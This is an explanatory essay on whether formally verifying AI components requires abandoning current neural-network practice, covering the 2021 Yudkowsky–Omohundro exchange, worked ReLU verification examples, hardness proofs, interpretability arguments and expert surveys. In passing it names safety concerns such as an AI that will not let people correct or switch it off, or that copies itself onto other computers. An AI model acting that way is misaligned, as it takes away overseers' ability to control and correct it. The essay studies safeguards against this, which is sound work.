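# Whether formally verified AI components require a major shift in machine learning paradigms

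## The claim and the terms it depends on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Chip designers and writers of critical software have relied on it for decades. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are trained rather than written line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on a body of data. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can verify neural networks to a standard that matters for safety, or whether the field would first have to build AI differently.

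### The exchange of September 2021

An early and blunt statement of the disagreement comes from a chat session that Eliezer Yudkowsky held with invited guests in early September 2021. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published a lightly edited transcript of the session. Most of the guests stayed anonymous, but Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave his name and listed fourteen intuitions about why mathematical proof could keep powerful AI safe.

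Omohundro's case starts from simple formal systems, in which people can already write down mathematics, the laws of physics, computer hardware, programming languages and learning algorithms. His example was Metamath, a library of formal proofs that covers roughly an undergraduate degree in mathematics. Checking proofs takes little computation, and a Metamath verifier written in 500 lines of Python gets quickly through all 38,000 theorems. Finding proofs takes more. For that, Omohundro pointed to GPT-f, an early language-model prover that could prove 56 per cent of Metamath's theorems. He expected similar systems soon to prove any theorem simple enough for a human mathematician to prove in a day.

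He then turned to engineering, arguing that people could define limits on behaviour that rule out danger but still allow useful work, build automatic checkers for those limits, and eventually mandate hardware that checks the proof before running any AI software. His examples of valuable jobs that can be formally specified and require no unsafe operations were compiling programs and designing proteins and nanosystems. He saw no fundamental obstacle, though getting society to adopt the scheme was a separate problem.

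Yudkowsky asked whether Omohundro was picturing artificial general intelligence (AGI) built 70 years later under entirely different paradigms. His example of modern machine learning was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games. He could not see anyone proving a theorem which implied that such a system was corrigible (roughly, that it lets people correct it or switch it off) or that nothing inside it was trying to harm humans. He expected it to be very hard to prove anything that corresponds to people staying alive in the outside world when enormous vectors of floating-point numbers (the computer's format for decimals) do the important computation.

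Omohundro answered that interval computation routinely provides provable bounds on floating-point calculations and takes little compute. An anonymous guest objected that such proofs are too low-level because they describe the local execution of an algorithm and leave out what the numbers represent. Yudkowsky agreed and asked how anyone gets from error bounds on matrix multiplications to a statement about what a mind is trying to do.

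Omohundro replied with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. To prove that it will stay, engineers need a formal description of where the robot is and where the premises end, and a formal model of the hardware and software. He thought this was fairly easy, a more careful version of ordinary engineering. He added that every true property of a finite system has a proof, but the proof may be very long and hard to find, so the encoding has to suit the property. He named probabilistic circuits as one promising encoding. They represent probability distributions as networks of sums and products, and they seemed to him well suited to proofs.

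Yudkowsky responded with his other argument. Even if machine learning somehow produced readable representations instead of the float vectors, the machine would still have inferred them by itself. They would have no comments, would divide the world differently from human concepts, and would not match reality exactly. A theorem about steering outcomes inside such a learned model would therefore not guarantee safety outside it. He called the difference between what people can prove and what they want to be true a "type-gap", and added that the whole scenario "would require some major total shift in ML paradigms".

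In MIRI's transcript, the phrase applies to the readable representations, and Yudkowsky treats the shift as necessary but insufficient. He did not claim that nothing could be proved about networks, and he closed by inviting Omohundro to prove whatever he liked about the arithmetic, since floating-point error was never the danger. Omohundro also wanted the shift. He described the dominant approach, large networks trained on big noisy data sets, as "a very temporary state of affairs", and hoped that its waste of computation would drive the field towards better-controlled representations. The two men were closer than the tone suggests on whether present networks would have to be replaced, but they disagreed about how soon that would happen and what a proof would be worth afterwards.

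### Networks, proofs and checkers

A neural network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a table of numbers (the weight matrix A), a list of numbers (the bias b) and an activation function f. The layer takes weighted sums of its input numbers x, shifts them by b and applies f, which gives the output f(Ax + b). This output is the next layer's input. In a ReLU network, f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers each layer outputs, change with the input. The "giant vectors" of the 2021 exchange consist of weights, biases and activations.

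Bollig compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms always sum to x₂, so the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. A reader can quickly work this out from the weights, and it holds for all inputs. The second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but the weights do not make clear what it computes.

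Formal verification turns that impression into a definite question. It requires a specification, which states the property exactly; a mathematical model of the system; a proof that the model satisfies the specification; and a checker, a program that confirms each step of the proof. For Bollig's second network, the specification could be that whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10, the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.1. The model is the formula with its nine weights and one non-zero bias. Two of the three sample inputs are in that range, and the network meets the specification on both.

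The proof is short for the half of the range where x₂ is at least as large as x₁. The third unit outputs zero and the other two pass on their sums unchanged, so the network computes −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07, which is always within 0.07 of x₂. The property fails on the other half. For the inputs (10, 0), the second unit outputs zero and the network outputs 10.853.

The sample inputs did not reveal this because each test checks only one input, a limitation that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes for networks in vehicles, avionics and medical diagnosis. A proof covers every input in a region. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes a specification as one condition on the input and one on the output. A verifier either proves that every input meeting the first condition leads to an output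 meeting the second, or returns a counterexample such as (10, 0).

The property researchers study most is local robustness, which holds when no change below a given size to a given image alters the label the classifier assigns. Bollig lists other properties that can be stated exactly: a loan model should give the same answer when only the applicant's gender differs, and a small network should agree with the large one it replaces. It is harder to state exactly when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network.

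*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it declares true everything that is true. Soundness determines how far to trust a verifier, and completeness determines how often it will help. A sound but incomplete tool may answer "unknown" about a property that holds. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that a test suite used as a verifier is unsound, because it accepts any program that passes the chosen tests, even an incorrect one. Soundness is also relative to the model and the specification. A sound verifier can certify a pointless property, and a proof about a network with exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed copy, whose rounding varies with hardware and software.

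Unreadable weights do not by themselves make it impossible to prove properties of a neural network, and networks compare rather well with ordinary software in this respect. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out any general-purpose program analysis that is both sound and complete, so tools such as Dafny and Verus, which check code against specifications, sometimes fail to verify correct programs. For ReLU networks, however, Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every specification in a broad logical language of linear comparisons between inputs and outputs.

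### What "component", "feasible" and "verified" can mean

An AI component is part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from training on data. It can be a small network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions, or one of the networks inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) describes AlphaGo as a traditional game-playing system that searches a tree of possible moves, with deep networks choosing the branches and evaluating the positions. At the other extreme, the component is a general agent with little conventional software around it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system, which leaves less for people to control actively. Yudkowsky was talking about a whole AGI with float vectors at its core. The opacity of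 such a system is a separate matter from whether engineers can verify a collision-avoidance network, so verifying the network would not refute him.

"Feasible" also has a range of meanings. Omohundro's remark that every true property of a finite system has a proof is about possibility in principle, and it puts no limit on the proof's length. Network verification is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known method explodes with the size of the problem in the worst case. However, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also notes that practical verifiers have recently improved rapidly. One way to make verification practical is to accept an inexact answer. Tools can solve the problem exactly when the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, as with ReLU, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) observes that they often relax the problem for efficiency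 and compute bounds that enclose the output.

Competitive cost is an even harder standard, because a developer can always choose the unverified product. Omohundro has since written in forum comments that people can already design systems with proved safety properties, but that the work is laborious and usually attempted only when the stakes are high. He expects AI to make it fast and cheap. Someone can accept this forecast and still doubt that the proofs will cover the right properties.

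What "verified" means depends on the property being proved. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, asked for proofs that AI systems will not copy themselves onto other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people, and he called these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a more demanding standard, which requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A robustness proof for an image classifier would not qualify on its own, because it does not cover the effects of the classifier's answers. Yudkowsky's standard, a theorem that amounts to the AI not killing everybody, is even further from such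 a proof.

### Five degrees of change

The remaining vague term is "major shift". Proposals for verified AI can be sorted into five degrees, according to how much of current practice they would require giving up.

| Degree of change | What the finished component is | What differs from usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact verification | An ordinary trained network | Nothing before the proof begins |
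| Training for verifiability | A neural network | The training or architecture, so that proofs become easier |
| Substitute representation | A learned model of another kind, such as a tree ensemble, a logic circuit or a probabilistic circuit | The form in which the model stores what it has learned |
| Verified program | Ordinary code with a machine-checked proof | Networks help to find and write the code but need not run in the component |
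| Explicit beliefs and goals | A system whose world model and aims are separate, inspectable parts | The design of the whole system |

Much of the technical literature calls after-the-fact verification simply "neural network verification". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes it as reasoning over a trained network to prove functional properties. Training for verifiability takes the proof into account earlier but keeps the networks and gradient descent, the standard method of making many small adjustments that each reduce the error. The probabilistic circuits that Omohundro recommended in 2021 are substitute representations, though they still learn from data.

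In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They call this view controversial. They would still use neural networks to discover algorithms, because they think networks are powerful thanks to how they learn. A network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so training can follow a gradient towards a better answer, which a search through all possible Python programs cannot do. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code can run it about as efficiently. Under their proposal, AI may write the code and the proof, but people must not let it write the proof-checker.

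The plan depends on extracting the network's knowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to turn all of its own black-box knowledge into code may have to be at AGI level already, which could be too late. Their alternative is to have another AI extract the algorithm from the trained network. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. The Singapore Consensus predicts that only a subset will be extractable, and gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother.

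The nearest worked-out proposal for explicit beliefs, as distinct from explicit goals, is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without acting on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes its learning as two tasks, finding weighted theories that account for the observed data and turning those theories into probabilities for the answers to any question. Ordinary end-to-end training learns to predict without formulating the theories. At the time of the proposal, the algorithms had not been tried at the scale of the largest AI systems. *AI and World Models* (2026) sketches a companion, Engineer AI, which would design devices and prove them safe enough relative to a world model. Conventional software would check the proofs. The paper also notes that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference.

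Whether a given degree of change amounts to a paradigm shift depends on how the paradigm is defined. In his Senate testimony, Russell said that for most of its history AI proceeded by deliberate, component-based and mathematically rigorous design, and that within about a decade deep learning replaced this with end-to-end training of huge networks. Compared with that change, verifying a network after it is trained is not a shift at all, and training for verifiability is a change of method within the existing paradigm. Building a system with explicit beliefs and goals could fairly be called a paradigm shift, even if networks filled in some of the system's parts.

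People can reasonably disagree about whether substitute representations and verified programs amount to a paradigm shift. Verified programs don't change the paradigm if it is defined by how systems learn, since laboratories would still train large networks and would only stop deploying them directly. They are a complete break if it is defined, as Yudkowsky did, by where the finished system stores its knowledge. Substitute representations are also a break under that second definition, a small one if a tree ensemble takes over a task with a few dozen inputs and a drastic one if a circuit has to replace a language model.

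Yudkowsky's claim is most vulnerable to verification methods that require the least change to machine learning. If engineers can prove a safety-relevant property of an ordinary network, or of one trained for verifiability, with drawbacks developers would accept, then he was wrong about the need for a shift for components of that kind. He was right that the float vectors had to be replaced, whatever the change is called, if such proofs are possible only with substitute representations or verified programs. His type-gap objection would stand in either case, because it applies to any learned model of the world, readable or not.

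## Arguments about whether capable AI can have understandable internals

The argument for replacing the float vectors uses a rule of thumb from security engineering that people get secure artefacts by restricting how they build them, and rarely by securing them afterwards. A programmer knows that her own code has no backdoor because she would have had to put it there. Someone who downloads a compiled program from a stranger has to study the machine instructions to rule out a backdoor, which is far harder. A language model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, looks more like the downloaded program.

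The comparison is unfair in one respect, because engineers know where the parameters came from. They wrote the training code and chose the data. But they lack an invariant, a property that every step of a process preserves. A programmer can prove that a loop never overruns its memory by showing that it starts within bounds and that each pass keeps it there. Ordinary gradient descent has no known invariant that bears on security. Framing the problem as a missing invariant suggests a milder remedy than Yudkowsky's, because engineers could keep the network and look for a training method that preserves a useful property.

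Restricted construction also makes proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so searching for one proof of length 2n means covering about 2²ⁿ candidates, while searching for two proofs of length n means covering only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about a trillion candidates compared with two million. Good programmers make this split possible by dividing their code into functions and knowing why each one should work. End-to-end training has no such step, so researchers who want to divide a network must first find out whether it has separable parts.

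Supporters of the rule use the Collatz conjecture to illustrate the risk of building AI without the rule. The conjecture concerns a process that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. It states that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it despite decades of work. Supporters argue that if a process this simple can appear inside a mass of learned arithmetic, a proof about the whole system may be infeasible, and it would be wiser to use only construction methods that never produce such problems.

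Critics of the analogy replied that mathematicians have proved a good deal about Collatz. For all sufficiently large n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers from 1 to n reach 1, and computers have confirmed the conjecture for every starting number up to 2⁷¹. That range includes every 64-bit number, so a program with 64-bit inputs is known to reach 1 on all of them, provided it can store the larger numbers the sequence passes through (the sequence starting at 27 rises to 9,232).

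The reply also applies to deployed networks, which take inputs from finite ranges. A simple network passes each input through a fixed number of layers, without Collatz's open-ended repetition, though a language model that feeds its own output back in comes closer. A finite input range doesn't by itself make exhaustive checking practical, since a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values. Still, Collatz shows only that intractable problems can arise from simple arithmetic, not how often they arise in trained networks.

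### Whether intelligence has to be connectionist

The opposing case begins with the observation that every known generally capable system, from animal brains to language models, is connectionist, meaning that it consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Other evidence also fits what we would expect if intelligence could arise in no other way. Animals became cleverer by evolving larger brains, even when this made birth more dangerous, while flying species, which cannot carry the weight, evolved smaller, more tightly packed neurons. Researchers spent decades hand-building systems for vision and translation, and neural networks then overtook those systems within a few years.

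The biological half of this record is weak evidence, because evolution proceeds by small changes, which favours structures that can improve gradually, and it never selected brains for being easy to read. The engineering half is harder to dismiss, because people wanted readable systems and funded them. The expert systems of the 1980s stored knowledge as definitions and rules, and the long-running Cyc project tried to write down common sense by hand, but learned systems beat these systems on nearly every benchmark.

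But those failures are mainly evidence against writing knowledge in by hand, which hardly anyone in the present dispute proposes. Both sides expect a capable system to learn for itself that tyres are usually black, but they disagree about the form in which it could store that fact. The successes have not all come from connectionism alone either, since AlphaGo reached its level of play by combining neural networks with an explicit tree search.

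Another claim is that matrices are the most readable form of connectionism available. Neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one synapse is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly note that researchers on artificial networks have access to every neuron's activity and every weight, and can build simplified networks to study. The claim seems right about existing alternatives, but a system can be much easier to read than a brain and still be too hard for anyone to verify.

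The most consequential claim is that a network is hard to understand because of what it has learned, regardless of how that knowledge is represented. Suppose another kind of model, trained on all human text, predicted the next word as well as GPT-4. It would need much the same knowledge of chess, penguins and poetry, and there is little reason to expect such a model to be simple. If this is right, switching to a different representation would not make models of that ability much easier to understand.

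One argument that capable AI could have understandable internals is a thought experiment in which a vast team of skilled programmers writes a chatbot by hand in clean, well-commented Python. The program would have a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra and a rhyme checker for verse. It would also have a list of facts, including "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that entry, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from its poems about Antarctica. No one knows how to build such a program, by hand or by algorithm, that matches a modern language model. But the example illustrates the difference between size and opacity. The program would be enormous because its subject is enormous, but a reader could still follow any part of it.

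Another answer is that some of a network's opacity comes from its format, meaning how it represents what it has learned, rather than from its subject matter. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit takes part in several unrelated concepts. Researchers also find explanations of a network that look convincing but later turn out to be illusions. A better format might remove this part of the opacity, but nobody has a principled estimate of how large it is.

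Full readability may also be more than safety requires. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a world model and, separately, a value function, which scores how good each outcome would be. Both may be opaque, but engineers know which is which, and they could examine or replace the value function without understanding the whole world model. For a system that knows much more than people do, this partial understanding may be the only realistic hope, since people could not understand some parts of its world model in any format.

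It is doubtful how much the separation helps. MuZero, Yudkowsky's example in 2021, already learns a model of its environment as well as a value estimate, and its designers did not prescribe what the model's internal states mean. A value function over such states cannot be simple in any useful sense. For it to favour outcomes in which people are alive, someone has to find out which internal states represent living people.

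### What a label is worth

That problem does not go away when the states have names, according to Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small network of causes of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram amounts to a formula for the probability of any combination of the five variables:

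P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Each factor is the probability of one variable given the variables that directly influence it. Wentworth argues that the model looks transparent only because of the words that label its variables, which play no part in the mathematics. Replacing them with random strings leaves the numbers unchanged, and the same mathematics could be used to model sleep, exercise and room temperature.

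Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the symbols inside a model to things outside it. He argues that a node labelled "tree" is no more certain to track trees than an unlabelled neuron, and that checking either is the same task. He adds that it may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because its opacity is obvious, whereas people are tempted to think they know what a node called "sprinkler" represents. Before his post, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

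Wentworth's argument is a weaker objection to verification than to interpretation. A proof that the last variable has a probability below 0.1 whenever the second and third are off remains valid if all the names are replaced with random strings. But people need meaningful labels to decide whether the theorem is worth having. This problem is close to Yudkowsky's type-gap objection, and it applies most strongly to the theorems he wanted, which are about what a system is trying to do. A theorem about only inputs and outputs, such as sensor readings and rudder angles, does not depend on what the internal nodes represent.

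The replies mostly accept the argument's logic but dispute the strength of its conclusion. In a later review of the post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, called its point true and important but its title too strong. A probabilistic program that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is understandable in practice. Byrnes thought a more defensible title would say that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

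Commenters on Wentworth's post argued instead that knowing how a system computes its answers is useful even without knowing what its variables represent. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known algorithm for probabilistic inference over a large web of variables, they would count that as a big advance, even before identifying any of the variables. Someone who builds the system as a probabilistic model knows the algorithm from the start. Each restriction on how a system can compute its answers also leaves less room for dangerous computation and less for an inspector to search. This seems to be the best of the replies for verification, because a proof can use a known algorithm even if the variables remain unidentified.

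A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as code, went further and argued that large models need not be opaque. The researcher's examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Each is a large symbolic model of part of the world, too complex for any one person to hold in mind but still far more readable than a trained network. However, people wrote all three, and the researcher conceded that program synthesis, which writes such code automatically, was in its infancy. Learned examples, such as a recogniser of handwritten characters, are tiny by comparison. A model of everything might be a billion times more complicated, and it is unclear who would give English names to a great physicist's hunches.

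The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the pessimists a slogan: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." A commenter in the same discussion replied that this was an exaggeration, since even the character recogniser is useful, and proposed "too simple to be sufficient for AGI" instead. The amended version is more plausible and allows for an interpretable component that does one limited job.

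### Networks that discover and code that runs

Tegmark and Omohundro agree with Yudkowsky about the finished product but with his critics about learning, since they want networks to discover the algorithms and verified code to run them. They suggest that the code might be more efficient than the networks, citing evidence that networks do worse than older methods at basic tasks such as interpolation in a few dimensions.

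Interpolating in a few dimensions is much simpler than holding a conversation. If language models are hard to read mainly because they contain so much knowledge, code with the same abilities would be hard to read too, and the verifier would have to check an enormous program instead of an enormous matrix. The code would still be more modular, provided the extraction produced real modules and not just a transcription of the weights. Tegmark said in late 2025 that his team was applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. People already know how to write messaging apps, so success there would be little evidence that the approach works for knowledge that exists only inside a network.

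Their paper also describes a way around this dispute. An AI that nobody understands could attach a safety proof to each action it recommends, and a small, trusted checker could accept or reject the proof without assessing the AI's motives. The AI's internals could then stay unreadable, but the guarantee would depend on the formal statement of which actions are safe and on the world model used to define "safe".

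### Surveys, forecasts and a bet

No public survey or forecast appears to ask whether verified AI components will need a new paradigm. The closest is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which invited 515 researchers and received ratings from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated research areas in their own fields from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (importance) and that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress (tractability). The survey ranked 76 areas by the product of their average importance and tractability scores.

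| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Pretraining alterations to improve interpretability | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

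With so few raters, the ranking means little, and the spread of opinion is more informative. Raters disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area in the survey. The published mean and variance for importance are possible only if seven or eight of the twelve raters gave the top mark and three or four gave a 1 or a 2. Experts who know the subject seem to be split between those who think it is very important and those who think it is not, with almost nobody in between.

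Prediction markets provide very little evidence on this question. Manifold's *What will be true about safe AI?* is a play-money market on the properties of the first AI that alignment researchers agree is provably safe. It will resolve when Yudkowsky agrees that such an AI exists. A copy of the page showed 78 per cent for "mechanistically interpretable" and 52 per cent for "not machine learning based", apparently based on three traders.

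Other forecasting questions concern proof in general. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85 per cent chance that, before 2030, an AI will be able to translate any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check. Traders on Manifold's *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* gave a 17 per cent chance that a proof language such as Lean or Dafny will enter the top ten of a popularity index for programming languages. According to the market's description, verifying seL4, an operating-system core, by traditional methods took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

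In the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a sceptic staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 over a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. The sceptic wins if no such design with at least three working copies exists by the end of 2026, or if someone picks the lock. The supporter wins if credible expert attempts have failed by the end of 2027. At those odds, the supporter breaks even with a 9 per cent chance of success. The lock has no learned components, so the bet tests whether people can write a specification that holds in the physical world. Its outcome will not show whether they can understand a trained model's matrices.

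### Where argument runs out

Reasoning from principle can show that a node's label doesn't prove what the node represents, and that a theorem about a system's inputs and outputs does not require an explanation of what happens in between. It can also show that the evidence from brains and chatbots comes from systems with very broad abilities. A component that steers an aircraft needs far less knowledge than a person has, so the breadth of human knowledge is a weak argument against a readable or provable version of that component.

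The remaining disagreements are about quantities, such as how much accuracy a model loses when its designers restrict its form, how fast the resources needed for proofs increase as networks grow, and how much of a network's knowledge people can move into code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, calls one such disagreement an empirical question, namely whether interpretable world models or interpretable policies are easier to create in a given domain.

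## What mathematics says about proving properties of networks

How fast proofs grow is partly a mathematical question, and a network small enough to work through by hand shows where the growth comes from. The network takes one number x between −1 and 1. Its two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because, for any x, one unit is zero and the other equals |x|, so y = |x|, which is at most 1.

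Interval propagation, the kind of calculation Omohundro recommended in 2021, is the least computationally demanding way to look for a proof. The verifier sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, so the proof attempt fails. The bound of 2 is sound, but the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent although both depend on x. It therefore allows for both units being 1 at once, which no input can cause.

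Splitting the range of x at zero fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

### The number of cases

A unit is undecided if some of the inputs in question switch it on and others switch it off. Each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations a verifier may have to consider, so n of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten undecided units give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Each case is easy by itself because the network is a linear function once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. Standard methods can check linear conditions on that function in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

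Many combinations may be impossible. In the worked example, two units allow four combinations, but the two cases above were enough. In a network with a single input and one hidden layer, each unit switches at most once along the input line, so a hundred units cut the line into no more than 101 pieces. More inputs and more layers allow many more pieces.

Guy Katz and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that no method can avoid the explosion for every network unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the argument and repaired them. The argument concerns the problem of deciding, given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, whether any permitted input leads to an output that meets the output conditions. In verification, the output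 conditions describe forbidden behaviour, so the answer "no" means that no permitted input causes it.

This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for one of them would be a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Here the certificate is the on-or-off setting of every ReLU. Once these settings are fixed, only a linear problem remains, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

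To prove hardness, they turn logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each of n variables so that every clause on a list holds. A clause has three entries, each of them a variable or its negation, and it holds if at least one entry is true. Sälzer and Lange give each variable an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 and build a network with one hidden layer that computes

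y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ adds up the entries of clause j, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. Each |xᵢ − ½| takes two ReLU units, just as |x| does in the worked example. These terms add up to n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the network then subtracts something for every clause that fails. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that y always stays below n/2 means proving that the puzzle has none. Katz and colleagues had also tried to force each input close to 0 or 1, but their construction accepted every value in between.

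Verification remains hard in the worst case even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also remains hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

The result also qualifies Omohundro's remark that every true property of a finite system has a proof. A violation of a specification always has a short certificate, but the absence of a violation may not. If NP differs from coNP, a second widely held conjecture, some true specifications of ReLU networks have no proof of reasonable length in any format that a checker can verify quickly. Their proofs may be too long to write down, in which case fast proof-checking does not help.

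Changing the representation makes verification easier only if the new one is less expressive in a way that simplifies the checking. Verifying logic circuits is still at least as hard as solving 3SAT, since a 3SAT puzzle is itself a small logic circuit. A verifier can check a single decision tree in polynomial time because each leaf covers one box of inputs and can be checked separately. Researchers have extended polynomial-time verification to some special ensembles of trees.

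### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

NP-completeness limits methods that must work for every network, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The proof constructs hard networks by encoding hard problems in their weights, and nobody has shown that training a network to avoid collisions also encodes such problems. Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the structural requirements for hardness. This means they belong to a class that includes some very hard networks, but it is little evidence of how common the hard ones are. Chip designers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, the general form of 3SAT, although it is also NP-complete.

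The difficulty of a particular proof depends heavily on its specification. If the worked example only has to cover values of x between 0.2 and 1, both units are decided, and interval propagation gives the exact bound without splitting. A robustness specification covers a small box around one image and may leave few units undecided, while one that covers an aircraft's whole operating range will usually leave more. Verifiers can also rule out many cases at once when a rough bound settles them.

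Approximate answers are still hard to compute in the worst case. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem of finding a network's smallest and largest outputs to within a tolerance δ, when its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least ½, the problem is trivial, because ½ is always a close enough answer for both. For any smaller δ, it is harder than an NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption. Practical tools avoid this difficulty by not guaranteeing how tight their bounds will be. Another option is to give up certainty and accept heuristic explanations of a network's behaviour instead of proofs.

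Replacing ReLU with another common activation function does not help either. Wang and colleagues show that nearly all activation functions in use, including the smooth sigmoid and tanh curves, can approximate a step from 0 to 1. Steps are enough to build logical operations. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, a step applied to X + Y − 1.5 computes "X and Y", and one applied to X + Y − 0.5 computes "X or Y".

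### Loops and finite hardware

Bollig's algorithm for deciding specifications covers feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed number of layers. Bollig's lecture notes also include a proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable for recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves as they read a sequence of inputs. The emptiness problem is, roughly, whether a network accepts at least one input sequence, and no algorithm can answer it correctly for every recurrent network.

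Such a result depends on sequences of unlimited length and numbers of unlimited precision. If the length is limited, an engineer can unroll a recurrent ReLU network into an ordinary feed-forward one. If each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many internal states, and searching through them will eventually settle the question. Real hardware always stores numbers this way, which introduces rounding errors.

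The same reasoning applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models. If input length is limited, a verifier can in principle decide any exact property of the next output by trying every input, but there are far too many to try, as there are even for small images. Verifying deployed systems is therefore decidable, but it would take impossibly long unless the verifier can exploit some structure in the network.

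### What intervals can certify

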